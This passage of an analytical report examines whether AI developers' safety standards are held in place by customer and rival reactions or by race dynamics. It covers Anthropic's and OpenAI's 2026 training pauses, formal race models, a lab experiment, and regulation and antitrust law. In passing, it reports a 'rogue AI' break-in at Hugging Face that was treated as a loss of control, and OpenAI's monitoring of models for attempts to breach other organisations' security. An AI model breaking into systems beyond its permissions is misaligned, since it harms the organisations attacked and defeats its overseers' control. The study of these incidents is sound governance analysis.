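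Investors didn't seem to expect the November delay to ruin Anthropic. Its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement and closed 15.9 per cent higher, at $106.45. The rise is only weak evidence that investors value caution, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and large movements were likely. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some investors may have bought shares because they thought its models were more powerful than they had known.

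Customers had nothing to react to yet. As Rojas points out, every existing Claude model remained available, and Anthropic hadn't named the delayed one or given it a release date. If Anthropic loses customers because of the delay, it will probably lose them in 2027, when a competitor might have the better model. Users did complain. One commenter under Amodei's post hoped Google would crush both Anthropic and OpenAI, but someone who writes this may well keep paying for Claude.

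Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has criticised the company's strategy, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't. We can't tell from the public record of these pauses how many customers Anthropic gave up.

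### Anthropic's rules for matching upwards

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes when the company would follow rivals that are more careful. The current version as of early December, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The appendix covers three scenarios, two of which concern "highly capable" models, defined in the policy as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

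In the scenario called "Anthropic in the lead", the company has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It then requires a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delays development and release until it can make one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic is therefore promising to tighten alone when it would lose few customers by doing so, because they would have no equally capable model to switch to.

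The next scenario, "Competitors have strong safety measures", applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay its own models until it can. The promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors falls short. If every developer adopted this rule, each would be strict when the rest were strict, but they could also all stay lax while waiting for one another.

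A single careful rival is enough to trigger Anthropic's "general upleveling" commitment. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's precaution is significantly better than its own equivalent, and could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a "significant effort" to do at least as well, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so. The cost condition gives Anthropic some room to refuse. For example, a filter that interrupts programming might cost Anthropic much more than it would cost a rival with few programmers among its users.

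Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. Still, its wording on tightening is firmer than the matching clauses on loosening. Anthropic "will" follow a stricter rival under these conditions, whereas OpenAI only "may" adjust its safeguards in response to a laxer one. A kink would require the opposite pattern, with rivals more ready to follow loosening than tightening.

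A promise like this can reduce a rival's losses from moving first. In the earlier example, a developer that tightens alone loses 600,000 customers, of whom 100,000 give up on AI and 500,000 switch. Suppose half of those who switch would go to Anthropic. If Anthropic tightens too, those 250,000 stay, and the developer loses 350,000 customers worth 3.5 instead of 6. With direct costs of 2, tightening is then worthwhile at any *H* above 5.5, instead of only above 8. This works only if the developer trusts that Anthropic will notice the change and act on it. Anthropic didn't mention these rules in its account of its August pause, and it gave other reasons for the delay in November.

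### The race to the top

Amodei makes a broader argument, which he calls the "race to the top", for why rivals should follow a careful company. He argues that when Anthropic shows a responsible practice is possible, competition pushes other companies to adopt it. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept the job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

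Competition for recruits could remove the kink even if customers dislike strictness. In the earlier case, two developers each had an *H* of 4.5, and when one tightened, the other gained 5 by ignoring the move but only 1.5 by copying it. If the second developer also loses recruits worth 4 when it ignores the move, its gain falls to 1, which is less than it would gain by copying. A company that competes for a few hundred exceptional researchers might care more about losing them than about losing a few hundred thousand subscribers.

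Amodei doesn't say what X was in these cases or which companies changed, and he has an obvious interest in the story. But there is independent evidence that staff matter. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it hadn't paused in August. Its head of safety systems and several other senior people had recently left. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) notes that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI days before Amodei's September essay.

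These departures support a slightly different argument from Amodei's. Researchers who leave because they find their own company reckless raise its *H* directly, whatever its rivals do. Amodei's argument requires researchers to compare companies, so that one company's precaution makes another look worse. Both pressures lead to stricter standards, but only the comparison makes rivals match a company that tightens.

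Mowshowitz likes the recruitment story but sees how candidates could mislead companies. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has to seem like a good fit, and may praise one of its safety practices for that reason. The company they turned down then overestimates how much the practice matters to recruits. If Mowshowitz is right about this, rivals match the practice more readily than researchers' real preferences would justify, at least until they find out. He thinks the results are usually good anyway.

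Mowshowitz has a more serious objection to the race as a whole. To lead on safety, Anthropic also builds the most capable models it can, which encourages others to build them faster. Amodei accepts this tension. He says the strategy can work for a company that is behind but works best for the leader, and that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate, so he thinks a stricter standard doesn't make up for the faster progress that comes with it.

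This race can be slow. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published its own, and some developers still had none in July 2026. Pressure to become safer doesn't guarantee that every company becomes safe enough, and one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The result of the fourth test

The fourth test was whether rivals leave their standards alone when one developer tightens. Rivals do tighten too when a precaution doesn't make their models less useful to paying customers. Other companies followed Anthropic in publishing frameworks, and OpenAI promised to follow it on embedded evaluators. Under the kinked demand curve, rivals have little reason to hold back on such precautions.

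The August pauses can't settle the question, because both companies had accidents to respond to and neither seems to have waited for the other. The November delay is a better test, but it was only days old in early December. OpenAI first responded by proposing common rules, as the theory would predict for a developer that doesn't want to tighten alone. It would count against the theory if a rival with a model ready to train or release held it back in early 2027 because Anthropic had done so, without an accident or a legal requirement of its own.

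The main steps since July mostly concerned security, monitoring and the pace of development. None was a stricter refusal policy that a rival then had to copy or ignore, so the fourth test has hardly been tried on refusals, where the kink should be strongest.

Together with the weak evidence that rivals match loosening, this leaves little support for a wide band. If developers expect rivals to match 30 per cent of any move, up or down, the two limits in the worked example meet at an *H* of 6.5 and the band disappears. A developer below that point loosens and one above it tightens, so a serious accident could switch a developer from one to the other.

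## Do models of an AI race explain the pattern better?

Race models explain the slowdowns of 2026 better than the kinked demand curve does. In a race model, companies take risks because they want to be first or fear that a rival will be. These motives fit decisions about training and release dates, which customers barely notice. Race models explain chatbot refusals less well, because most of these models leave out users who dislike a cautious chatbot.

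### The first race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave the first formal account of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster.

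The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, and everyone gets 0 if there is. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the resulting incentive: a team that cuts safety is more likely to win, but it also encourages the others to cut theirs.

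Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5, and both know that one is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the other team could win with a level just under 0.4, for an expected value of almost 0.4. Letting the leader win would give it only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it would cut its safety. The leader can prevent this by choosing 0.4 instead. The other team would then need a level below 0.2 to win, and it would gain nothing by doing so because losing already gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The race therefore ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time. If the lead were only 0.1, the leader would choose 0.2, and the risk would be 80 per cent.

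In this model, safety depends on how far ahead the leader is, so it changes whenever the gap changes. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model when it has a significant lead, but not otherwise, fits this well. However, teams in the model don't match each other's changes in safety, because each team chooses only once. According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, more teams, more enmity between them, and more knowledge about each other can all increase the danger.

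Polborn (2025) explains a shared level without a kink. His players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In equilibrium, they all choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. This is an advantage over the kink, which doesn't explain why standards should be equal. But the virology questions showed that AI developers' standards are far from equal, so Polborn's prediction of equal levels doesn't fit them well.

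### Releasing early or waiting

Choi and colleagues model two firms that each have a possibly unsafe AI system and decide whether to release it now or test it for one more period. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe when it is released, and its owner then pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. If a firm releases a safe system before its rival does, it keeps more than half of the market afterwards.

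Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms each have an AI system ready to release. Each system has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, independently of the other, and a period of testing would reveal any danger. A safe system earns 100 a period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs the firm 450. A firm on its own that releases now expects to earn 80 and lose 90, an average loss of 10. If the two firms cared only about their joint profit, both would wait.

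But there is a 64 per cent chance that both systems are safe. If the first firm to release keeps 60 per cent of the market instead of 50, it gains an extra 10 in those cases, or 6.4 on average. A firm that releases early alone is 3.6 worse off than if it had waited. If its rival also releases early, they share the market and each has an expected loss of 5 instead of 10. The firm also avoids being the latecomer, which is worth 6.4, so it is 1.4 better off than if it had waited. The table shows the gain from an early release for different first-mover advantages.

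| First mover's later share of the market | Gain if the rival waits | Gain if the rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | −6.8 | −1.8 |
| 60% | −3.6 | +1.4 |
| 70% | +2.8 | +7.8 |

At 55 per cent both firms wait, and at 70 per cent both release early. At 60 per cent each firm does whatever it expects the other to do, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". The race becomes more likely if the two systems are similar, because similarity raises the chance that both are safe. If the systems were certain to be alike, that chance would rise to 80 per cent, and being first would be worth 8 instead of 6.4.

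At a 60 per cent share, both waiting and releasing early can last if an unsafe release costs between 432 and 464. Two firms that are waiting at 450 would still wait if the cost fell to 440, but not if it fell to 430. Two firms that are releasing early would continue if it rose to 460. From outside, this would look like the band around a kink, because standards would stay the same when costs changed slightly. But it doesn't require customers to dislike safety or firms to respond to each other's moves.

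In the same model, firms can also be too cautious. Suppose an unsafe release loses a firm 700, the two systems are certain to be alike, and testing reveals nothing. The first firm to release would lose 60 on average in the first period and earn 48 in the second, for an overall loss of 12. Its rival could wait to see what happened and then earn 32 at no risk. Neither firm will go first, even though the two would gain 20 in total if one did.

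Choi and colleagues find that as the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the market goes from a race to the bottom to firms waiting too long. When the chance is higher still, no firm releases early, whether the firms compete or cooperate. AI developers learn from each other's accidents, as Anthropic did when it checked its own tests after reading about the Hugging Face break-in. There is less evidence that any of them has held back a model so that a rival could find the dangers first.

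### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms with limited resources racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The more resources a firm puts into speed, the more likely it is to build AGI first, but the less it has left for safety. The UChicago News article discussed earlier is about this study, as the original notice from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) confirms.

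When the same total resources are divided among more firms, each firm spends a larger share of its own on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. In Polborn's model from the previous year, players instead become less reckless as their number grows. The effect of a new competitor therefore depends heavily on how the race works.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, above which all of them keep racing even though they now expect to lose from AGI. Suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, whoever builds it, and the winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe. The winner's expected payoff is then 40 − 60 = −20, and a firm with a one-in-two chance of winning expects 20 − 60 = −40. That firm stays in the race because it would expect −60 if it dropped out and others built AGI anyway.

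This helps explain how a developer can warn about AI and build it at the same time. It also shows why the prospect of greater harm may not slow a developer down. If a rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway, a developer avoids very little harm by holding back, so its *H* stays small however terrible the catastrophe is.

The model contradicts the kinked demand curve about what happens when one firm tightens its safety standards. If a firm can credibly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, presumably because a slower rival is less likely to beat them and speed is therefore worth less. But the commitment has to be credible, and Anthropic can extend or end its training delay whenever it likes.

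### Two firms that can slow down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to describing the events of 2026. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a pause (0) to full speed (1). The highest safe level of capability rises at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Once the more capable firm passes that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

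This example takes its rates from one of their illustrations and adds a constant risk of disaster. A firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 for each unit of capability it gains and shrinks at a rate of 1 for each unit its rival gains. Firms discount future profit at a rate of 3 per period, and the safe level rises by 0.5 per period. Let *h* be the rate at which disaster strikes once the leader has passed the safe level.

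Both firms start exactly at the safe level. If they race, their profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If they keep pace with safety, their profits grow at only 0.5, but there is no risk of disaster. The value of each profit stream is 1/(discount rate − growth rate + disaster rate). With a discount rate of 3, keeping pace is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4, and racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + *h*), where *h* is the disaster rate.

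| Disaster rate (*h*) | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing |

At a disaster rate *h* of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but racing can still last because neither gains by slowing down alone. A firm that is slightly ahead can give up one unit of capability by staying at the safe level, which means going at half speed for two periods and removes 2*h* of risk. The firm loses 2 from the lower capability if its rival keeps racing, but only 1 if the rival slows down too. It is therefore willing to slow down alone if *h* is above 1, but only together with its rival if *h* is between 0.5 and 1.

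Within that range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, as in Maskin and Tirole's price model. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with two remarks from January 2026 that fit this range. Demis Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

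The August pauses look more like behavior in the range above 1, because OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training without waiting for the other. After their accidents, the companies could have raised their estimates of *h* for that kind of training, while the rest of their work stayed in the middle range. However, nobody has measured *h*, so the model can fit many different events, which is partly why it fits these.

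In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is ahead slows down while the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up, and only then do both pace themselves. This matters for Anthropic's November delay because a rival that carries on at full speed after the leader slows down may still be on its way to cooperating. If the safe level is very far behind, though, the leader doesn't slow down at all.

Firms can sustain pacing because each expects the other to race if it breaks away. This is like the lower half of the kink, where a firm doesn't loosen its standard because it expects its rivals to match. When both firms are racing and *h* is 0.9, neither slows down, because the other would keep racing. This is like the upper half. In the kinked demand curve, both reactions occur at the same standard, but here one occurs when both firms are pacing and the other when both are racing.

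Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a rival sees a firm's progress only when the firm deploys a model, the firm can build a lead before the rival responds. In the example with *h* at 0.9, pacing can last if the delay before the rival responds is no longer than about 0.6 of a period. When *h* is 0.7, and the danger is a weaker deterrent, the limit is about 0.2 of a period.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Quicker detection doesn't always help, because when trust is moderate it can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

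Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that openness makes pacing easier. The results probably differ because teams in the earlier model make a single choice after learning how close the race is, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other repeatedly. A firm that sees its rival slow down can then slow down too.

### How far would rivals follow?

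Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three labs that start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and end with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they take 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If they all followed the rule that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 per cent.

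If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only part of the way, and how they respond depends on what the prize is like. In the model of strictness, *p*, the share of a tightening that rivals match, would then be between 0 and 1, which would narrow the band.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and are not measurements. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on making models more capable, then worked out how strongly they must want to win for this to make sense. Any of that spending that the other motives in his model couldn't explain was therefore attributed to a desire to win. The model gives a useful idea of how much a common pace could matter, but it can't show that the desire to win drives real labs.

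### A race between 338 players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behave in a simple race. Of the 471 people they recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice.

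The table shows how many points a player earned in a round.

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A Safe choice moved a company forward by one step and an Unsafe choice by one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the points.

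The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner that chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 in the low-risk group, 27 in the middle group and 7 in the high-risk group. Yet after the first round, players in these groups chose Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but the extra risk made no difference. Players' general willingness to gamble also did not predict how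 often they chose Unsafe.

The rival's previous move mattered more. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. Given how common Unsafe choices were overall, this corresponds to players choosing Unsafe roughly 67 per cent of the time after an Unsafe move and 46 per cent after a Safe one. The effect was weaker in the analysis planned before the experiment, where the odds were about 1.3 times as high among players who had just chosen Safe themselves. That difference could be chance (p = 0.057).

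The kinked demand curve requires players to copy a rival's Unsafe move more readily than a Safe one. A fuller version of the analysis allows a rough check of this for players in an average position in the race. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the odds of choosing Safe were about 2.8 times as high after a rival's Safe move as after an Unsafe one. Players therefore followed a rival towards safety at least as readily as away from it, although the difference between these figures could be chance.

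The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Simpler versions of the analysis showed no clear effect of position.

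The experiment has serious limits as a guide to AI companies. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of rivals' moves and race position only after their planned predictions had failed. Players also responded to everything that had happened earlier in the race, so the analysis can't isolate the effect of a single move. The experiment had no customers, and players could choose only between two levels of safety.

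The setback also affected only the winner, so players in the high-risk group could do better by losing on purpose. The researchers' own model favours a strategy that starts with Safe and then copies the rival, partly because a player using it against an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind and so avoids the risk. In a real race, coming second would not protect a company from a catastrophe. Still, this experiment is the closest there is to a laboratory test of matching in an AI race, and its results do not support the asymmetry that the kink needs.

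### How the explanations differ

The table compares the kinked demand curve with the four main race models.

| | Kinked demand curve | Armstrong and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps the level in place | Lost customers after tightening, matching after loosening | A steady gap between leader and follower | Expectations about when the rival will release | A steady number of firms and amount of resources | Expectations that the rival will race, or pace |
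| Who must react | Customers to tightening, rivals to loosening | Nobody, since teams choose once | Nobody, since firms choose at the same time | Rivals, if one firm commits to safety | The rival, to speeding up and slowing down |
| Effect of a rise in own harm cost | None within the band, then tightening | More safety | None within a range, then a later release | Probably more safety, but firms may race on | None within a range, then pacing |
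| Joint slide or joint rise | Both, outside the band | Slide if the gap closes, rise if it widens | Both, as sudden changes in timing | Slide if more firms enter, rise after a commitment | Both |

The two models differ on precautions that customers can't see. The kinked demand curve doesn't apply to these, but a developer in a race has reason to cut them when a rival is close behind. A race therefore explains OpenAI's shorter testing times in 2025 more naturally than a kink does. Company records could show whether testing time usually shrinks as a competitor's release approaches.

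Researchers could also compare how developers respond to harm to one company and to danger to all of them. If a court ordered one developer to pay heavy damages for something only its model had done, only that developer's *H* would rise much, and the kink predicts that only that developer might tighten its standards. If a discovery showed that every advanced model was more dangerous than people had thought, Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that all the developers might switch from racing to pacing. The accidents of summer 2026 were closer to the second case, since each company could see that its own models might do what the other's had done.

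Rivals' responses to Anthropic's training delay will be informative. The kinked demand curve predicts that rivals will keep their own pace and take any customers Anthropic loses. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that rivals will slow down if they believe Anthropic will stick to the delay, and Gan predicts a partial slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival that is behind races first and slows down later, so its behavior after catching up will be more informative than its behavior in the first few weeks.

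None of these race models explains why a developer would loosen a filter that interrupts its customers' programming. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's filters after users complained, which had little to do with building a more powerful AI first. The model of strictness is still the more natural starting point for explaining refusals, even if the evidence for its kink is weak.

### Small changes in the cost of safety

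The fifth test was whether developers keep their standards when safety becomes slightly cheaper or more expensive. Nobody seems to have tracked a developer's costs and standards together closely enough to tell. OpenAI accepted expensive monitoring in August after a serious accident. Its harm cost had probably risen at the same time, so the decision doesn't show how it would respond to a change in the cost of safety alone.

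Fable 5's biology filters are weak evidence against the kink. Soon after Anthropic built more precise filters, it began interrupting users much less often. But the improvement was large, and Anthropic had promised it. A kink could still prevent developers from responding to a small improvement.

In the experiment, players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent behaved much like those facing 60 per cent, as they would if a kink kept behaviour the same across a wide range of risk. But the two groups were different people, and no player saw the risk change during a race. A kink is also unlikely to explain the similarity because it would require players to copy Unsafe moves more readily than Safe ones, and they copied Safe moves at least as readily.

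Even a clear pass would not show that a kink exists, because models of an AI race also predict that firms will stay put after small changes. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms that are both waiting will keep waiting after a small change in cost. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that are both racing will keep racing after a small rise in risk. To attribute the pattern to a kink, researchers would also need evidence about how customers and rivals react.

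## Do laws, shared evaluators or agreements set the common level instead?

Laws determine much of what AI developers publish about safety, but little of how cautious their models are. Shared evaluators probably make developers' tests more alike, though each company still decides how to respond to the results. An agreement between rivals could set a common level, but it might be illegal in the United States. If any of these did hold standards in place, developers could stay at a shared level without a kink in the demand curve.

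### What the laws require

California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, in 2025. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the law leaves companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach.

According to a comparison by the law firm Davis Polk, both laws place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they define danger thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and protect their models from theft. Neither law sets the thresholds or the safeguards. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons.

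The European Union's AI Act goes further by placing binding duties on developers of the most advanced models. A voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't on the list, but the AI Act still applies to it.

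| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Who sets the danger thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, which must justify them |
| Must the developer hold back a model it judges too risky? | Only if its own framework says so | Only if its own framework says so | Yes, if it signed the safety chapter |
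| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets signatories go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They must leave a safety margin and explain their decision to the EU's AI Office. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, but as a signatory it still has a similar one in Europe. But each signatory decides what counts as acceptable, so two of them could keep the same promise at very different levels of risk.

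Some of the Code's duties depend on what other developers do. The Code defines "best practice" as what developers of the most advanced models accept as the best methods, and the "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Signatories must use evaluations that are at least state of the art. If one developer invents a better test, the others may have to adopt something as good. In the model of strictness, this raises *p*, the share of one developer's tightening that rivals match, and narrows the band.

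The Code also contains something like a matching clause, which exempts a developer from its security requirements for any model less capable than one anybody can download. The reasoning, which resembles Google DeepMind's, is that thieves have little to gain from stealing a model when a better one is free.

### Does practice sit at the legal minimum?

Leading developers do more than the laws require, which suggests that laws don't set the common level. No law made OpenAI and Anthropic stop some of their training in the summer of 2026, or made Anthropic delay its next model in November. There is also no legal minimum for refusals. The Code mentions training a model to refuse certain requests only as one example of a safeguard, which leaves room for the wide differences in how models answered the virology questions.

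The law has had more effect on what developers write down. Every signatory of the Code's safety chapter must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This requirement probably explains why OpenAI's document for regulators covers manipulation although its main framework doesn't. So there seems to be a common minimum for what developers' documents cover.

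The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in that minimum. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California didn't think the incident met SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. Under both American laws, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. New York will require reports within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, but its criteria are the same, so a similar break-in might go unreported there too.

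The size of the fines also matters. In the earlier worked example, a developer with an own harm cost (*H*) of 1 gained $2 million a month by loosening its standard, even after every rival had followed. A single fine of $1 million would cancel two weeks of that gain. A European fine could be far larger, up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

The EU may struggle to use this power, though. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

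The US government has also restricted particular models. In June 2026 it restricted Anthropic's best models before OpenAI's, so Anthropic's customers could use a rival in the meantime. Such an order can hold back a model, but it doesn't give all developers the same standard.

### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to call for changes. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

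IT之家's *OpenAI一改此前立场，呼吁加州强化AI安全法案* (2026) reports that OpenAI now favours "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that could later become the basis of a national one. The company said recent events showed that more protection was needed.

OpenAI had announced its own expanded monitoring three days earlier, so it was asking California to make its rivals do something close to what it had already decided to do. We would expect this from a developer that has tightened its standards alone. In the worked example, such a developer has lost 600,000 customers, and a rule that made its rivals tighten too would bring back 500,000 of them.

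Monitoring fits the kinked demand curve poorly because customers can't see it, so OpenAI probably had few customers to win back. But it had a large computing bill that its rivals might not have been paying, which was a reason to ask for regulation. A company that has just had an embarrassing accident also has political reasons to ask for it.

### Shared evaluators

Two outside testers, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, have each tested systems at more than one leading company, which could spread a common practice without any law. Companies can also compare safety methods through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The companies that signed the EU's Code have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently.

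An evaluator that has built a test for one company can offer it to others at little extra cost. It also learns which precautions are practical, so a company finds it harder to call a precaution impossible when the evaluator has just seen it working elsewhere. This would explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the same grade for risk assessment in the July 2026 index even though their overall grades differed.

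Evaluators have much less influence over how developers respond to test results. METR can report a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring, but it can't make OpenAI fix it or delay a model. Two developers could get the same worrying result on the same test and respond quite differently. Shared evaluators therefore explain similar testing better than they explain similar refusals or release dates.

Laws, shared evaluators and agreements could also make a kink stronger or weaker. Rivals can't match a cut in red-teaming that they don't know about. If outside testers published how long each company spent on red-teaming, rivals would see cuts and could match them, but they would also see increases. Whether the kink became stronger or weaker would depend on whether rivals were more willing to match cuts or increases.

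Developers can also test each other's models directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the two companies used only already released models, and suspects that they feared legal trouble over unreleased ones.

### Tacit collusion and antitrust law

Tacit collusion means that rivals hold back from competing without agreeing to do so. Bhaskar noted that the modern versions of the kinked demand curve describe this kind of collusion. If developers keep their safeguards because each expects its rivals to match a loosening, they are tacitly colluding on safety. The kink is the mechanism of that collusion, so only an actual agreement would be a separate explanation.

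American antitrust law treats the two differently. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", so a plaintiff has to show an agreement. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering whether they had any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

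Suppose three developers agree to stop training whenever one of their models fails a safety test. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court might see it as an agreement to restrict output, one of the classic offences under the Act. If each developer instead decides on its own to shorten its testing, there is no agreement to prosecute, and customers get new models sooner. An agreement to loosen standards could also be illegal, but a developer that wants to loosen its standards can usually do so alone. One that fears losing customers if it tightens them needs its rivals to tighten theirs too.

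A developer may still tighten its standards by itself, as Anthropic did in November, but it runs into difficulty when it seeks assurance from rivals. OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that is close to building artificial general intelligence. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, which might amount to an agreement.

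Antitrust law can keep standards from rising even when every developer would like them to, because the legal risk can cancel the benefit of tightening together. In the worked example, developers with an *H* of 4.5 each gain $1.5 million a month if they all add a point of strictness. Customers who win an antitrust case can normally collect three times their losses. If a developer saw a one-in-four chance of having to pay for losses of $2 million a month, its expected bill would be a quarter of $6 million, or $1.5 million, which would cancel the gain.

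### The subscribers' lawsuit

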